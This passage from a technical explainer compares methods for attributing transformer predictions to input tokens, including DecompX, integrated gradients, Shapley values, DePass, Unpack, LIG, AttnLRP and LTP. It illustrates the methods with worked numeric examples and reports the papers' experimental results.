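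## Passing contributions through feed-forward layers

Attention mixes contributions from several tokens into the vector at each position. The feed-forward layer then processes each vector separately, so it cannot add contributions from new tokens, but it can enlarge one token's contribution and shrink another's. It also contains about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer layer. A method that leaves it out, as GlobEnc does, may misjudge which tokens contribute most to the transformer layer's output.

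### Why a nonlinearity has no unique split

The layer's two matrices are linear, so each contribution can be passed through them separately. Between the matrices, an activation function f acts on each entry of the expanded vector. These entries are called neurons, and the value that enters f is the neuron's pre-activation. The original transformer used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth variant. For both functions, f(a + b) generally differs from f(a) + f(b).

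Suppose tokens 1 and 2 contribute 3 and −2 to the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron, so the pre-activation and the output are both 1. To divide the output between the tokens, we need two numbers that add up to 1, and several pairs are reasonable. If we add token 1 first, the output rises to 3 and token 2 then lowers it to 1, which gives 3 and −2. If we add token 2 first, the output stays at 0 until token 1 raises it to 1, which gives 1 and 0. The average over both orders, 2 and −1, is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants.

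### One slope for every part

DecompX, the 2023 method of Modarressi and colleagues, divides a neuron's output by its pre-activation ζ and multiplies every token's part by the result:

θ = f(ζ) / ζ

If the parts ζ_k add up to ζ, the scaled parts θζ_k add up to θζ = f(ζ). The rule replaces the curve f with the straight line through the origin and the point (ζ, f(ζ)).

Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function f never decreases and that f(0) = 0. GELU decreases for some negative inputs, but they disregard this because its values there are small. They also considered giving each part its own slope, which they write might follow f more closely but would need more justification.

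With ReLU, the slope is 1 for a positive pre-activation and 0 for a negative one. The parts 3 and −2 therefore pass unchanged. The parts 2 and −3 both become zero, although the first alone would have activated the neuron. The second token gets no credit for switching the neuron off, even though removing it would raise the output from 0 to 2. The rule accounts for the output that the neuron produced, not for the output that a token prevented. (Value zeroing can register such effects, because it runs the feed-forward layer again on the changed vector.)

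GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so the slope GELU(ζ)/ζ is Φ(ζ). This slope is 0.84 for a pre-activation of 1 and 0.16 for −1. The parts 2 and −3, which sum to −1, therefore become about 0.32 and −0.48 instead of zero.

The rule scales all parts in a neuron by the same factor, so it can't change their relative sizes within that neuron. The overall balance between tokens changes because different neurons have different slopes. Suppose token 1 contributes (2, 1) to two ReLU neurons and token 2 contributes (1, −3). The pre-activations are 3 and −2, so the first neuron passes its parts on and the second sets them to zero. Before the activation, the contributions have lengths of 2.24 and 3.16, so token 2's is longer. Afterwards they are (2, 0) and (1, 0), so token 1's is twice as long as token 2's.

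### The same slope from integrated gradients

In their paper on feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. It multiplies each input's average gradient by the change in that input from its baseline value. The resulting contributions always add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs.

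They apply this method to the activation function alone and treat the tokens' parts a_1, …, a_n of a pre-activation as separate inputs. The baseline sets all of them to zero. If s is the sum of the parts, token j receives

a_j ∫₀¹ f′(ts) dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The derivative is the same for every token, because f depends only on the sum. For any nonzero s, the integral equals (f(s) − f(0)) / s. Since f(0) = 0, token j's share is

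a_j f(s) / s = θ a_j

This is DecompX's rule. Kobayashi and colleagues call it a coarse linear approximation and their own decomposition free of approximation, but both methods produce the same split when given the same parts. The integral has a small advantage when the pre-activation is exactly zero, because the division is then undefined while the integral gives f′(0), which is 0.5 for GELU.

Kobayashi and colleagues compute the integral numerically and warn that their analysis would require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. The equivalence reduces this computation because dividing f(s) by s replaces the integration, but the analysis still has to handle a vector for every pair of tokens in every layer.

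Kobayashi and colleagues treat the bias as a separate term with its own share of the neuron's output, so a token's share contains only what came from that token. DecompX instead either drops the biases or divides them among the tokens.

The contributions also depend on the choice of baseline. DecompX doesn't name one, but its line through the origin has the same effect as a baseline of zero, where even the bias is absent. This never happens in the actual network. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −2 and one token contributes 3. With a baseline of zero, the token is assigned 3 and the bias −2. If the baseline is the bias alone, the token is assigned 1, because it raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1. In both cases, the baseline output and the assigned contributions sum to the neuron's output of 1.

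Kobayashi and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with Shapley values, using BERT-tiny and ten film-review sentences of at most 15 tokens. The two methods gave similar estimates of how much each step changes the mix of tokens. For a 15-token input, Shapley values took more than 15 minutes to compute, while integrated gradients took less than a second. The methods agreed on averages in a very small model, but they can differ widely for a single neuron, as the ReLU example shows.

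### What feed-forward layers do to the mix

Kobayashi and colleagues used this decomposition to examine 11 versions of BERT and RoBERTa and two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT, on Wikipedia passages and film reviews. They scored each step with the reordering measure used for the normalizations, where 0 means the order of the contribution lengths stayed the same.

The feed-forward layers' average score on Wikipedia was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, lower than that of the normalizations in both models. In BERT-base, the feed-forward effect was largest in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. Across the models, encoders tended to show larger changes in their middle and late layers, and decoders in their early ones.

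The researchers then looked at which token pairs the feed-forward layers amplified most. In "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", BERT's last feed-forward layer increases the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position. GPT-2's third feed-forward layer increases the contribution of "rather" to "than". One researcher sorted the 50 most amplified pairs in each layer by hand. Many were pieces of one word or parts of a fixed expression, such as "soap opera" in BERT's first layer. In BERT's layer 11, several were two occurrences of the same word.

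Frequent co-occurrence doesn't explain the pattern. In BERT-base, a pair's gain correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with how strongly its two tokens are associated in Wikipedia. However, the researchers chose the categories after looking at strongly amplified pairs, and 50 pairs per layer are an extreme sample, so the result describes the strongest effects better than the typical ones.

### How the surrounding steps cancel the change

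Most of the feed-forward layer's reordering of token contributions disappears before the next attention step. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the contributions just before the feed-forward layer with those after the following residual connection and normalization, and found that the order had changed much less than the feed-forward output alone would suggest.

One reason is that the residual connection adds back the vector from before the feed-forward layer. In most layers, this vector has more than twice the norm of the feed-forward output, so the earlier balance between tokens has more influence on the sum. The difference in norm is smaller in BERT's layers 10 and 11 and in GPT-2's early layers, where the feed-forward layers change the balance relatively strongly.

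(The formula for this step in the paper's appendix adds the bypassed vector only to the token's own part. That appears to be a misprint, because the bypassed vector contains parts from all tokens and the total would otherwise be wrong.)

Normalization cancels more of the change because its learned scaling γ tends to shrink the few very large entries in the feed-forward output. In the layers with relatively large feed-forward effects, the correlation between γ and the average size of an entry ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT-base and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2, where the researchers took γ from the normalization at the start of the next layer. The linear correlation was much weaker in RoBERTa.

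When they left out the 1% of entries with the lowest γ, about 8 of 768, the feed-forward effect fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that these entries hold candidate changes to the mix that the normalization then removes, and see this as a sign of redundancy in the transformer. A simpler explanation is that the measurement exaggerates the effect, because a few large entries can dominate Euclidean length even if later computation hardly uses them.

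A feed-forward layer that has little effect on the mix of token contributions also isn't necessarily redundant, because it can change what a vector represents without changing the order of those contributions. For instance, if the layer changed the direction of every token's part but not its length, the measured effect on the mix would be zero.

### Whether including the layer improves token scores

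Modarressi and colleagues tested the practical value of the slope rule by adding the feed-forward layer to GlobEnc. They masked the tokens that each version ranked highest in BERT-base classifiers and measured AOPC, the average fall in the predicted class's probability:

| Task | GlobEnc | GlobEnc with feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.307 | 0.326 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.498 | 0.533 |
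| Matching questions with answers (QNLI) | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.401 | 0.406 |

The scores improved slightly on all four tasks. We would expect small gains if later steps cancel much of the reordering, although GlobEnc also loses information by reducing each vector to its length in every layer. Removing the feed-forward layers from DecompX, which keeps the vectors, also lowered its AOPC.

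### DePass: dividing a neuron's output by softmax

When large parts cancel, the slope rule can produce contributions much larger than the output they explain. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, avoid this in decoders by dividing each neuron's output with a softmax. If token m contributes a_m to the pre-activation, its share of the output is

exp(a_m) / Σ exp(a_m′)

where m′ runs over all tokens. The shares are positive and add up to 1. For contributions of 3 and −2 and an output of 1, the first token receives 0.993 and the second 0.007, so the second token's opposition disappears from the account.

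Softmax can assign most of a negative output to a token that pushed the pre-activation up. For example, SiLU, a smooth activation function similar to GELU, turns a pre-activation of −1 into about −0.27. If two tokens contributed 2 and −3 to that pre-activation, softmax assigns more than 99% of the output to the first token. The slope rule would give the tokens about 0.54 and −0.81.

Tokens that contribute nothing also receive a share, because exp(0) = 1. If one token contributes 3 and a hundred others contribute 0, the first gets only 17% of the output. In a decoder, tokens that come after a position contribute zero to it, so the formula as printed would credit them for a computation they can't have affected, unless the implementation leaves them out.

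The result also depends on how the tokenizer splits a word. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the two pieces of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43, but the word scores 6.38 when treated as one unit from the start. At a single neuron, by contrast, the slope rule always gives a word the sum of its pieces' shares.

Despite these drawbacks, softmax did better in the one direct comparison. Hong and colleagues tested three rules on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. One rule, which divides each activation linearly among its contributions, appears to be the slope rule. Masking the top 10% of tokens changed the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% with softmax and 59.4% with the linear split (higher is better). Keeping only the top 50% changed it by 81.6% and 92.3%, respectively (lower is better).

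A third rule, which subtracts the smallest contribution and then divides by the sum, ranked between the two. It also keeps all shares between 0 and 1, so the slope rule's weakness here may come from large contributions of opposite sign that build up over many layers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that softmax is a heuristic, and the comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

### Unpack: limiting the effect of cancellation

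In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose Unpack, a method that works backward from a prediction and passes on credit, a single number, instead of vectors. It first divides a feed-forward layer's credit among the layer's neurons according to how much each one adds in the direction under study. It then divides each neuron's credit among earlier parts of the model, such as attention heads and token embeddings, according to their shares of the neuron's pre-activation.

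Without further changes, this last step would be the slope rule in reverse, because a contribution r to a total s receives r/s of the neuron's credit. Like projection scores, these fractions become very large when contributions nearly cancel, and repeating the step at each layer can compound the problem.

Chen and colleagues therefore keep the size of the denominator to at least 80% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. For 3 and −2, that sum is 5, so the denominator is 4 instead of 1, and the fractions become 0.75 and −0.5. This limit prevents the fractions' absolute values from ever adding up to more than 1.25, but the fractions here add up to 0.25 instead of 1, so three-quarters of this neuron's credit is lost.

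The rules compare as follows for a ReLU neuron without a bias, taking the neuron's output as its credit in Unpack:

| Rule | Contributions 3 and −2, output 1 | Contributions 2 and −3, output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, or integrated gradients from zero | 3 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| DePass | 0.993 and 0.007 | 0 and 0 |
| Unpack | 0.75 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

Only the Shapley value assigns nonzero contributions when the neuron is off. These contributions reflect both that the first token would have activated the neuron and that the second prevented it.

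Unpack also drops the biases, which can reverse the sign of a contribution. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 2 and a single input that contributes −1, so its output is 1. Without the bias, the input's fraction is −1 divided by −1, so the entire output is attributed to an input that lowered it. Treating the bias as a separate term, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, would attribute −1 to the input and 2 to the bias.

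Chen and colleagues tested a related measure, the length of a component's contribution to the pre-activations of later feed-forward layers. They subtracted the component's vector from the inputs of those layers and recorded the change in perplexity. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average within-layer correlation between this length and the change in perplexity was between 0.86 and 0.96. This is good evidence that contributions to pre-activations indicate which components matter to feed-forward layers. The experiment doesn't test how Unpack divides a neuron's credit, because the measure is calculated before the activation function is applied.

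### Integrating over a whole module

In *LIG* (layer-wise integrated gradients), Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) apply integrated gradients to larger parts of BERT-base in two steps. The first step runs from the token vectors to the output of each attention head. The second runs from the head outputs to the end of the layer, through the output matrix, both normalizations and the feed-forward layer.

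Integrated gradients applies to functions that output a single number, so LIG uses the distance between the module's output at the baseline and its output along the path. In each step, LIG divides the contributions by their total. It then calculates a token's effect on the layer's output by multiplying the token's share in each head by that head's share in the second step and adding the products over all heads.

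LIG differs from the slope rule in that the attention weights and the normalizations' divisors change along the path, whereas the decompositions hold them at the values the model computed. LIG also produces one number for each pair of tokens instead of a vector, so it can't show whether two contributions cancel in a later layer.

Suzuki and colleagues used the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English sentences, to check whether the two steps together agree with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer at once. Agreement depended mainly on the baseline for attention. It was best when the baseline for every token was the vector of the token whose output they were measuring. The baseline for the second step made little difference.

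With the best attention baseline, a token that starts from its own vector doesn't move, so it automatically receives zero. Suzuki and colleagues estimate the token's own contribution separately, either from a second run with a zero baseline or from its attention to itself. The second step also varies only the head outputs, so the token's direct copy through the residual connection gets no share there. LIG is therefore poorly suited to comparing a token's own contribution with that of its context.

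### Gated feed-forward layers

Llama and Qwen models use a gated feed-forward layer, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities:

SiLU(g) × p

Two separate matrices compute g and p from the same incoming vector, so every token can contribute to both. Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU, the standard version of this design, among the activation functions their method covers. Integrated gradients still gives contributions that add up to the output, but it no longer yields a single slope for the neuron, because the neuron now depends on two sums instead of one.

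One option is to hold the gate, SiLU(g), at its computed value and multiply each token's part of p by it. The contributions then sum to the output, but a token that acts only through the gate gets no credit. Suppose token 1 supplies g = 2 and token 2 supplies p = 3, with ReLU in place of SiLU to keep the numbers simple. The output is 6, and deleting either token would reduce it to zero. Holding the gate fixed gives all 6 to token 2, while integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 3 to each token.

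Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama and Qwen models, which have gated feed-forward layers. But their formula has only one matrix before the activation function and doesn't show how they divide credit between the gate and the value it multiplies. Chen and colleagues defined Unpack for ReLU and GELU layers and tested it on GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates.

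## Following contributions from the input to the prediction

Attention mixes tokens in every layer, so tracing a prediction back to the input tokens requires combining contributions across layers. GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each layer to a matrix of scores and multiply the matrices, as rollout does. DecompX instead carries the contribution vectors from one layer to the next.

### What multiplying scores loses

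Suppose that after one layer, position 2 holds the vector (1, 2) and position 3 holds (−1, 2). Token 1 supplied (1, 0) to position 2 and (−1, 0) to position 3, which is possible if different heads moved its information to the two positions. Tokens 2 and 3 each supplied the remaining (0, 2) at their own position. In the next layer, position 4 takes half of each vector and nothing else, so its new vector is (0, 2).

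| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of position 2 after the first layer | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Part of position 3 after the first layer | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Part of position 4 if the vectors are carried forward | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Share of position 4 if scores are multiplied | 33% | 33% | 33% |

By both length and ALTI's closeness score, token 1 accounts for a third of position 2 and a third of position 3 in the first layer, and positions 2 and 3 each account for half of position 4 in the second layer. Multiplying the matrices therefore gives token 1 a share of ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅓ in position 4. But token 1's two contributions cancel when added as vectors, so it adds nothing to position 4.

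A sum of products of positive numbers is always positive, so non-negative scores can't give the right answer here. Allowing negative scores wouldn't help either. Token 1's part points partly in the same direction as the full vector at both positions, so its projection score is +20% at each, and multiplying the projection scores gives it 20% of position 4. Each score is based on comparing a part with the vector at its own position, but the cancellation depends on comparing parts at two different positions.

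Keeping the contribution vectors takes much more memory than keeping a score matrix. For a text of 128 tokens in BERT-base, a score matrix has 16,384 entries per layer, while a full set of vectors has about 12.6 million.

### How DecompX carries vectors to the prediction

At the input, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token. After that, DecompX writes the vector at position j as a sum of parts, x_j = Σ_k x_j←k, where x_j←k is the part that came from input token k. Modarressi and colleagues substitute this sum into the attention formula, so token k's part of the attention output at position i is

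Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_j←k W_V^h W_O^h

The sum over j collects everything from token k that reaches position i, whichever position it passes through. In the example, (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) cancel in this sum.

The residual connection then adds the part that token k already had at position i. DecompX splits both normalizations by holding their divisors fixed, and it uses the slope rule to pass the parts through the feed-forward layer. The resulting parts enter the next layer.

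Most of these steps also add a bias. To keep the parts adding up to the model's vectors, DecompX divides each bias b among the tokens. If z_k is token k's part before the bias is added, its share of b is

|b · z_k| / Σ_m |b · z_m|

For a bias of (1, 0) and parts of (3, 0), (−1, 5) and (0, 4), the shares are 75%, 25% and 0%. The second token receives a quarter of the bias even though its part points partly against the bias. Modarressi and colleagues reason that a bias most affects the parts that are long and aligned with it. Splitting the bias according to cosine similarity alone could give a share to tokens whose parts have almost no length, such as padding. They chose the rule after preliminary tests and acknowledge that other rules may work.

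In a BERT classifier, the final vector at the [CLS] position goes into a classification head, two small layers that produce one number, or logit, for each class. DecompX treats the head as another feed-forward layer, so each token receives a signed score for every class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit.

Following contributions through the classification head shows which words matter for each label. In an example from MNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, GlobEnc and ALTI mark the words "or bolted" as important. DecompX shows that these words matter for the label "contradiction" but not for "entailment", the label the model predicted. GlobEnc and ALTI stop before the head, so they give each word the same score for every label.

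### Which parts of DecompX matter

Modarressi and colleagues removed one component of DecompX at a time and measured AOPC, the average fall in probability after masking the top-ranked tokens. The table repeats the results for GlobEnc with feed-forward layers, which covers nearly the same parts of BERT but joins the layers by rollout:

| Version | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
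| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward layers | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward layers | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |

Leaving the classification head out of the decomposition worsens DecompX's results the most on all four tasks. Without the head, DecompX ranks tokens by the length of their part of the final [CLS] vector, which doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the predicted class. A word that counts against the class can then rank near the top, even though masking it would raise the class's probability.

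The last two rows compare vectors with rollout most closely, because both score tokens by vector length. Carrying the vectors works better on three tasks and worse on SST-2. ALTI, which also uses rollout, scores 0.416 on SST-2 and 0.469 on HateXplain, better than DecompX without its classification head. Modarressi and colleagues call the benefit of carrying vectors clear, but these figures suggest that it is modest without the classification head. Rollout can't use the head, because its scores are single numbers rather than vectors that can be passed through a classifier.

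Leaving out the feed-forward layers lowers AOPC on three tasks and makes almost no difference on QNLI. Leaving out the biases slightly improves three of the four results. Modarressi and colleagues keep the biases because these affect where scores fall relative to zero, and so whether a token counts for or against a class. In their example, the tokens have the same order with and without biases, but the separators receive disproportionate weight when the biases are left out. AOPC can't test this benefit because it depends only on the order of the tokens, and the experiment never masks special tokens. The signs of DecompX's scores are therefore less well tested than its rankings.

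### ALTI-Logit: what each word adds to the next one

A language model computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these logits into next-word probabilities. Each logit is the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a learned vector for the corresponding word. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term from the current token's embedding and one from each attention layer and each feed-forward layer.

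*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, by the group that developed ALTI, divides each attention term among the positions attended to. It takes the dot product of each position's contribution vector with the predicted word's vector. A result of 2 means that the position raised the word's logit by 2 in that layer.

The paper's simpler method, Logit, adds up these updates for each position and assumes that every position still represents only its own token. ALTI-Logit instead uses ALTI and rollout to estimate what share of each position's vector came from each input token, then divides the logit update in the same proportions. In the earlier example, "upon" received 6 points this way, 5 through one position and 1 through another. The method keeps direction and sign in the final step, but it estimates the earlier mixing with non-negative scores, so it can miss cancellations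 there.

A higher logit doesn't always mean a higher probability, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper therefore explains the difference between the logits of two candidate words. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The logits differ by 3.1, the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. ALTI-Logit attributes the preference for "has" mainly to "report", the word that determines the verb's form. In this example, two gradient methods and a method that deletes words fail to single out "report", and they disagree with one another.

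The researchers repeated this comparison on sentence pairs in which a grammatical rule identifies the decisive earlier word. Each explanation scored 1 if it ranked that word first, ½ if it ranked it second, and so on. They tested six models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. Logit and ALTI-Logit consistently did better than the gradient and deletion methods. The two did about equally well on most tasks, but ALTI-Logit was better at subject-verb agreement when the subject was far from the verb, where mixing between positions should matter more.

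Agreement between the scores and a grammar rule shows only that the scores are plausible, since a model could find the right verb form in some other way. But in GPT-2 XL, the scores were also related to the model's behaviour. The words that determine the correct verb form contributed less to the logit difference when the model preferred the ungrammatical form.

ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward terms back to words, so its token scores don't add up to the whole logit. In an example from the same paper, one feed-forward neuron raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies" after "William described this", and it does the same for other singular nouns after "this" and "that". ALTI-Logit gives "this" no credit for that effect, even though "this" requires a singular noun.

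### DePass: a full account of the logit in decoders

DePass extends the idea of DecompX to decoders. It carries each token's part through every layer, using its softmax rule for the feed-forward layers. It then takes the dot product of each final part with the predicted word's vector, and these scores add up to the logit.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", Hong and colleagues report these scores for two possible next words:

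| Token | "Paris" | "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Sum | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

"Capital" contributes most to the logit of "Paris", but it also contributes a lot to the logit of "known". "France" contributes slightly more than "capital" to the difference between the two logits. Scores that add up exactly to a logit can still give a misleading idea of why the model chose one word over another.

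DePass can also explain a value inside the model. Hong and colleagues applied it to features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's internal vectors into more interpretable parts. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about climate change. In one passage, its value at the word "environmental" was 7.47. The earlier word "climate" contributed 9.44 to this, and "environmental" itself contributed −0.66.

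To test DePass, Hong and colleagues masked the tokens it ranked highest in factual prompts and in sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". In the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, masking these tokens changed the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradient or attention methods. When they kept only each method's highest-ranked tokens, all methods performed similarly, with attention methods slightly ahead.

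They also tried to undo the effect of misinformation. They placed a false statement before a question and trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in the model's internal vectors. They then used DePass to find the input tokens that contributed most to the "untruthful" classification, and masked those tokens. On one set of factual questions, the false statements lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 60.6% to 3.3%, and masking raised it back to 59.2%. Masking the same number of tokens, chosen because their own vectors looked untruthful, raised it only to 16.0%. DePass outperformed this simpler method in all six models on those questions, but on a second dataset the simpler method did better in both Qwen models.

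A later comparison is less favourable. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, introduce a rival method, LTP, that works backward from the prediction. They replaced token embeddings with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct answer. Their total score is the area under the curve when the model keeps only the highest-ranked tokens, minus the area when those tokens are removed, so higher is better. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report:

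| Method | Factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

DePass did worse than plain attention on all three tasks and worse than chance on film reviews. The developers of a competing method ran this test, and they removed tokens differently than Hong and colleagues did. Still, the results make it doubtful that an exact decomposition of the logit reliably identifies the words a prediction depends on.

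DePass is also slow on long texts because the number of vectors grows with the square of the text's length. Hong and colleagues nevertheless describe its overhead as minimal, since its calculations can run in parallel. Jantsch and colleagues timed DePass and LTP with the same Llama model. On the questions about a passage, DePass took 5,452 seconds and LTP took 129. On the short factual prompts, DePass took 15 seconds and LTP took 5.

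### Unpack: tracing credit backward

Chen and colleagues tested Unpack on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small. They zeroed the token embeddings one at a time, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two probability curves. Unpack scored 0.085, compared with −0.001 for a random order.

Information Flow Routes, which passes ALTI's non-negative scores backward, scored 0.084. The scores it gives tokens have no sign and don't depend on which word the model predicts. Either the extra detail in Unpack matters little for ranking tokens in ordinary sentences, or this test is not sensitive enough to show its value.

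Another experiment shows the benefit of measuring contributions instead of attention. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a head's credit among the positions it attends to. One used attention weight alone, and the other used how far each position's weighted value vector extends in the direction of the layer's attention output. With attention weight alone, the first token, an attention sink, received the most credit in 32% of the sentences about Alice and Bob, 18% of factual prompts and 4% of ordinary sentences, but it never received the most credit with the other method.

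Unpack also depends on its limit on cancellation. In a test on 15 prompts, its rankings worked on 53% of them without the limit, no better than chance. They worked on all 15 with any limit of at least a quarter of the usual strength.

Unpack gives some credit to components that do nothing specific to the task. Chen and colleagues compared the Alice and Bob sentences with similar ones in which no name repeats. When no name repeated, the heads that earlier experiments had shown to cause the correct answer appeared much less often in Unpack's traces. Heads in the first layer received high credit in both kinds of sentence, so Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias. A large contribution therefore isn't enough to show that a component matters for the task.

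Unpack needs only one run of the model, but its preparation time grows with the number of heads, the length of the text and the square of the number of layers. Listing individual routes through the model takes much longer, so Unpack skips routes with very little credit. This doesn't affect the token scores.

### Words that steer attention

DecompX, ALTI-Logit and DePass treat the attention weights as fixed, so their contribution scores omit any effect a word has by changing those weights. This is the main objection to tracing contributions through value vectors.

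Suppose a head at the last position attends to "France", whose transformed value vector is (4, 0), and to "Spain", whose vector is (0, 4). The first coordinate feeds into the logit of "Paris". Without other context, the head would attend to both equally and output (2, 2). An earlier word changes the last position's query so that the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 and the output becomes (3.6, 0.4), which raises the first coordinate by 1.6. But if that word's own value vector adds nothing to the output, a decomposition gives the word a score of zero and assigns the full 3.6 to "France".

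Language models do use such mechanisms. In the Alice and Bob sentences, some GPT-2 heads copy names to the end, and others detect the repeated name. The detecting heads pass a signal to a third group of heads, which change the copying heads' queries so that the copying heads attend less to "Bob". The second "Bob" is important largely because of this effect on attention.

A decomposition with fixed weights still partly reflects this. When the copying heads attend less to "Bob", they contribute less from that token, so the token's score for predicting its own name falls. But the method can't show that the second "Bob" caused this shift in attention, or that it helped the prediction of "Alice" by doing so.

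Hong and colleagues treat fixing the weights as an advantage because it removes interactions between parts and lets the parts add up exactly. This is a reasonable answer to the objection if the aim is to describe what the output consists of, but not if the aim is to find out which words the prediction depended on.

### Giving credit to queries and keys

Another reply is to include the attention weights in the decomposition. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) passes relevance backward through the softmax to the queries and keys as well as to the values. Its variant CP-LRP treats the attention pattern as fixed, so comparing the two tests the objection fairly directly.

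In Chen and colleagues' test on 300 sentences, AttnLRP scored 0.066 and CP-LRP 0.049. AttnLRP ranked tokens better than chance on 99% of the sentences, and CP-LRP on 91%. Crediting tokens for their effect on attention therefore helped, but CP-LRP achieved most of the performance without it.

The difference is larger where steering is part of the task. Chen and colleagues measured the credit that a name receives for predicting itself, as a percentage of all positive credit. With AttnLRP, it was 54.5% for a name that occurred once and 2.1% for the second "Bob". With CP-LRP, which holds attention fixed, it was 73.9% and 26.2%. AttnLRP thus captures nearly all of the suppression, and CP-LRP captures a good part of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages have no independently known correct value.

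(AttnLRP's result also depends on what it explains. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and when Chen and colleagues used them directly, the scores added up to a negative number and the ranking came out reversed. AttnLRP then passed on only 6% of sentences. The 99% comes from subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary first.)

LTP uses the same kind of approximation for the softmax as AttnLRP. If t is the direction that raises the predicted word's logit, the effect of slightly raising token j's score before the softmax is

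α_ij (f(x_j) − y_i) · t

This is the derivative from the discussion of attention sinks, measured along t. Raising token j's score helps if its transformed value vector lies further along t than the head's current output.

The approximation can greatly understate a word's influence. In the example with France and Spain, the derivative for "France" is 0.9 × (4 − 3.6) = 0.36. To move the weights from equal to 0.9 and 0.1, the steering word must have raised the score of "France" by about 2.2 relative to "Spain". Multiplying the derivative by this increase gives an estimate of 0.79, about half the actual effect of 1.6. If the word had shifted attention further, raising the weight to 0.99, its actual effect would be 1.96, but the estimate would fall to 0.18. Jantsch and colleagues warn that their linear approximation may become less faithful when components interact strongly.

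LTP also does not decompose the logit exactly. The paper's normalized measure of the gap between a method's scores and the logit would be zero for an exact decomposition. On 200 factual prompts, it averaged 0.73 for LTP and 1.01 for gradient times input.

Unpack avoids derivatives. It keeps the computed attention weights but passes a third of each attended position's credit through each of the query, key and value. In the France and Spain example, a word that supplied the whole score for "France" through the query would receive a third of 3.6, or 1.2, and this share wouldn't shrink as the attention became more concentrated. However, the rule can credit words that had no effect on attention. A word that raises all positions' scores equally leaves the softmax weights unchanged but still receives a share for its contribution to the scores.

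The equal thirds are a convention, as is LTP's choice to give half of the credit to values and a quarter each to queries and keys. Jantsch and colleagues tested different divisions on factual prompts, changing the division between the gate and the value in feed-forward neurons at the same time. LTP ranked tokens best when 50% to 70% of the credit went through values and their feed-forward counterparts, and ranked the model's heads and neurons best at about 20%. Sending all credit through the values, which is closest to what DecompX and DePass do, was not best in either case.

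These replies address attention but not normalization. Unpack and LTP still fix each normalization's divisor at the value the model computed. A token can lengthen the residual stream vector and so shrink what every other token passes on to the next sublayer, but neither method attributes that effect to the token.

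## Measuring contributions by intervention

An intervention removes part of the computation, reruns the rest of the network and measures how much the result changes. Unlike a decomposition, it doesn't require a rule for dividing credit at every nonlinear step, where the available rules give different results. Value zeroing removes a token's value vector, while attention knockout stops another position from attending to that token.

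### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues introduced value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Run the model normally and store the layer's inputs, attention weights and output vectors x̃_i.
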